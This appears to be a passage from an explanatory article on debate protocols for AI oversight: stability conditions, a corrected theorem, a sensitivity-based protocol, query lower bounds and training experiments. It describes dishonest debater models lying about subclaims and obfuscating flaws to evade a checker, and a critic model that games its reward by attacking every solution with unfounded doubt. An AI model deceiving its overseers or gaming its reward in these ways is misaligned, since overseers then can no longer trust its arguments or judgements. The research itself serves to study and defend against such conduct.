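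Nobody can run this procedure, because every correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable B exists, but training still has to produce it. The bound on B's size also rises steeply with the number of subclaims, q, because B has to represent a probability for each of the 2^q possible combinations of answers. The bound grows with the square of 2^q, which is about a million for ten subclaims. A therefore has to split claims into a few parts at a time.

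The argument also assumes that B can access whatever A knows. A commenter on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving asked what happens if A knows where the flaw is and B doesn't. Irving replied that A and B are meant to be the same model or similar models, and that B should be able to see A's reasoning or context. If A were much stronger, it could use arguments that B couldn't defend against.

### Why honest arguments have to be stable

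Suppose instead that all ten subclaims are true and A is honest. A dishonest B can give the same answers as before: the main claim is false, and each subclaim has a 1/10 chance of being the false one. These estimates are consistent with each other. A knows that every subclaim is true, but whichever one it picks, B's probability is off by only 0.1. B's answer on the main claim is off by 1, yet B is penalized for only a tenth of that error, or a hundredth after another split of the same kind.

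Completeness therefore requires stability, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities can't change the main claim's probability much. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever B's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability these imply for the main claim is off by at most ρε. The argument with ten necessary parts has ρ = 10. If the main claim depends on a majority vote among 99 true subclaims, ρ is about 2, because B has to make at least 50 of them fail together to make the main claim fail.

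To hide an error of size ε in the main claim, B needs an error of at least ε/ρ in some subclaim, which an honest A finds and picks. The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ each round, so B loses at least as much on the smaller error as it would have on the original one. B can delay this loss until the human judges the last claim, but can't reduce it.

After d rounds, an honest A with a stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever B does. Against a suitable B, an A that answers only 70% of questions correctly earns on average at most 70% of that amount, plus a small amount that B can reduce by using more computation. Soundness doesn't require stability, so a dishonest A gains nothing by making its argument unstable. But the incentive to be honest is small. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, this minimum reward for honesty is 1/4,096 of the largest amount at stake in the final round.

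### The error in the 2025 version

The June 2025 preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true given the answers to the earlier ones. According to a footnote in the July 2026 revision, this made the main theorem wrong, and the revision's last three authors found and fixed the error. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, the overall chance that each subclaim is true.

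The two definitions differ when errors are correlated. Suppose 99 papers all support a conclusion, and B claims there is a 1% chance that all of them are wrong at once. Each paper's marginal probability is off by 1%, and so is the probability for the majority vote. The old definition, however, required each paper to remain at least 99% likely to be right even if all the earlier ones were wrong. This made it almost impossible for a majority to be wrong, so the definition did not cover a B that makes all its errors together.

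The old theorem required ρ = 1/2, meaning errors had to shrink by at least half from the subclaims to the main claim. Under the corrected definition, no argument can meet this requirement if some combination of wrong subclaims would overturn its conclusion, because B can always assign probability ε to that combination and shift the conclusion by the full ε. The new theorem allows errors to grow, and the honest reward shrinks accordingly.

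The 2025 version also gave a method for making arguments stable, based on John von Neumann's way of building reliable machines from unreliable parts. If every human judgement in an argument had enough independent pieces of evidence behind it, A could replace each judgement with a majority vote over that evidence. The protocol could not check that the evidence was really independent, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues had warned that safety would depend on this. The revision drops the method. Majority votes can still have a low ρ, but the theory no longer guarantees a stable argument wherever there is plenty of independent evidence.

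### Letting B object to a fragile argument

The revision also points out that ρ-stability is the same thing as a bound on fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many inputs an algorithm has to read. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use this to design a simpler protocol, in which B no longer estimates anything:

1. A splits the current claim into subclaims and says which are true. By a rule that everyone has agreed on beforehand, these answers must imply A's answer to the current claim.
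2. B calculates the fractional block sensitivity of the split. If it exceeds a fixed limit, A loses.
3. Otherwise, B picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim.
4. After d rounds, a human judges the remaining claim. A wins if the human agrees with A's answer.

To calculate the sensitivity, B gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more. If reversing A's answers to a set of subclaims would overturn the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition. B then picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight.

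If A's conclusion is false, correcting all of A's false answers would overturn it. The false answers therefore have a combined weight of at least 1, out of a total of ρ, so B has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one. B doesn't need to know which answers are false, or even whether any are.

Li and colleagues give the example of an AI that claims a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose A says that 66 of 99 papers do. If most papers don't support the assumption, at most 49 do, so A is lying about at least 17 of the 66. B picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a paper A lied about, which corresponds to ρ = 4. If B can repeat this 16 times, it has only about a 1% chance of missing every lie.

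If A says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single lie is enough to change the result. In this case ρ = 50, and B has to check all 50 papers to be sure. Under the new rules, B objects to the split instead. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, since an argument based on fuzzy human judgements shouldn't depend on any one of them being exactly right.

Over d rounds, B's chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 subclaims per split, five rounds and ρ = 4, the chance is at least 1 in 1,024, even though the full tree has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. Around 4,700 debates would catch a lie with 99% probability. A higher limit on ρ would let A use more arguments, but B would need more debates to check them.

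The guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate in two ways. It holds for every question, whereas the earlier one holds on average over a distribution of questions. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning that each side does best by following the protocol whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, B's winning strategy depends on A's, so A has to commit to a strategy first and B adapts to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating B several times during training for each update to A. Li and colleagues expect their version to be easier to train, but they haven't tested it.

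### A limit on what any protocol can do

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by querying H. If every split in A's argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the questions at the bottom are all different, a reliable check needs Ω(ρ^d) queries to H, meaning that the number of queries grows at least as fast as ρ^d.

Suppose a checker makes m queries while examining a true claim. The proof shows that changing some set of answers at the bottom of the tree would overturn the claim, yet the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of querying any of them, so it would usually miss the change. To be right 90% of the time with both the original and the changed answers, it needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d queries, or about 820 when ρ = 4 and d = 5.

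The bound applies even if the checker can see the whole tree and choose each question based on the previous answers. It limits the total number of queries by B and V, so it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where V asks a human (H) about only one step but B consults H throughout the transcript.

### What this does to the factoring argument

In the factoring example, A claims that x is prime because none of 1,000 intervals contains a factor. This argument is a pure conjunction, so a single false subclaim overturns the conclusion, and the argument's sensitivity is therefore 1,000. If the limit on sensitivity is 4, B objects, and A loses without anyone having to find a factor.

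A could stay below the limit by splitting the range in half each time, since a conjunction of two claims has a sensitivity of only 2. But the debate has to end with a claim that a human can judge, and for a number as long as RSA-2048, it would take about 2,000 halvings to make the intervals small enough. The protocol allows only d rounds, so A would run out long before then.

If x is prime, the interval argument is correct, but an honest A who uses it loses in the same way. Here, A has a better argument, based on the Miller–Rabin test. The test checks x against a randomly chosen number, and at least three quarters of the possible choices expose a composite x. A can claim that x passes for each choice in a large random sample. If x is composite, most of those claims will almost certainly be false, so B can easily find a false one. The main dispute is whether honest debaters usually have such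 an alternative.

### Are honest arguments ever this robust?

Barnes praised the technical work in her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But she didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscation is a problem for recursive oversight, and she found the paper's title "a bit misleading". Stability rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct, so the protocol didn't solve the examples in her original post.

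She was commenting on the 2025 definition. The corrected definition is slightly more permissive, because A can now use a short conjunction if the limit on ρ is high enough. But this doesn't save any work, because a conjunction of q subclaims has ρ = q, so after d rounds the number of debates needed grows with q^d, the number of claims in the whole tree. The lower bound shows that a protocol can't avoid this growth if it can only access human judgement through queries.

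Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case sketch, asked Barnes why the result shouldn't change people's minds. He thought most people didn't know that obfuscation threatens only completeness. He suggested that her concern might instead be that a proof that a small B exists is too weak to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, and pointed again to her unsolved examples.

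Irving agreed with Barnes's overall assessment. He added that an honest A must be able to answer its own subclaims, as well as find a stable, compact argument. Without this condition, one could rewrite a problem with the algebra behind IP = PSPACE and get plenty of independent evidence for any true answer, but the debaters couldn't evaluate it.

Barnes saw two ways debate might still work. The first is that obfuscated arguments might be hard to construct in practice, or debaters might usually have a compact, stable argument for what they know. She acknowledged that the honest players in her physics debates might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. The second is a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would know where to look if an argument contained a flaw. They would know where to look in a proof that a primality test works, but not in the list of intervals.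 Such a protocol could accept some long, fragile arguments that the current ones reject. Li and colleagues likewise suggest drawing on B's ability to solve the same problems as A, which their protocol does not use.

### Experiments that miss the problem

Irving wrote in the same discussion that experiments since the original work had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He wanted more debates with human participants and datasets designed to provoke obfuscation. Barnes favoured using well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and requiring them to reach the right answer very reliably, not just more often than a baseline.

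Pfau proposed a debate over whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, where only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models on prover-estimator debate about reading comprehension questions. B's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and A barely changed. A's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what the models can learn by gradient-based training. But they used shallow debates, planted no hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation, so the result is stronger evidence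 about how hard the protocol is to train than about whether it stops a capable A from obfuscating.

Other experiments don't split claims recursively. In Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which concerns reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model reads the full transcript and decides whether A was right. The July 2026 forum post *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a similar setup for competition mathematics, in which A proposes a solution, B criticises it and a weaker model judges. A's solutions became more accurate during training. But B learned to attack every solution in harsh, general terms, sometimes after agreeing with it, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions.

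This is the opposite of obfuscation, a failure Barnes and Christiano had warned about in which B defeats correct arguments by expressing general doubt. B faced no penalty for unfounded criticism in that game, but in prover-estimator debate it would have to state its doubt as a probability, and an honest A with a stable argument could get B penalized for it.
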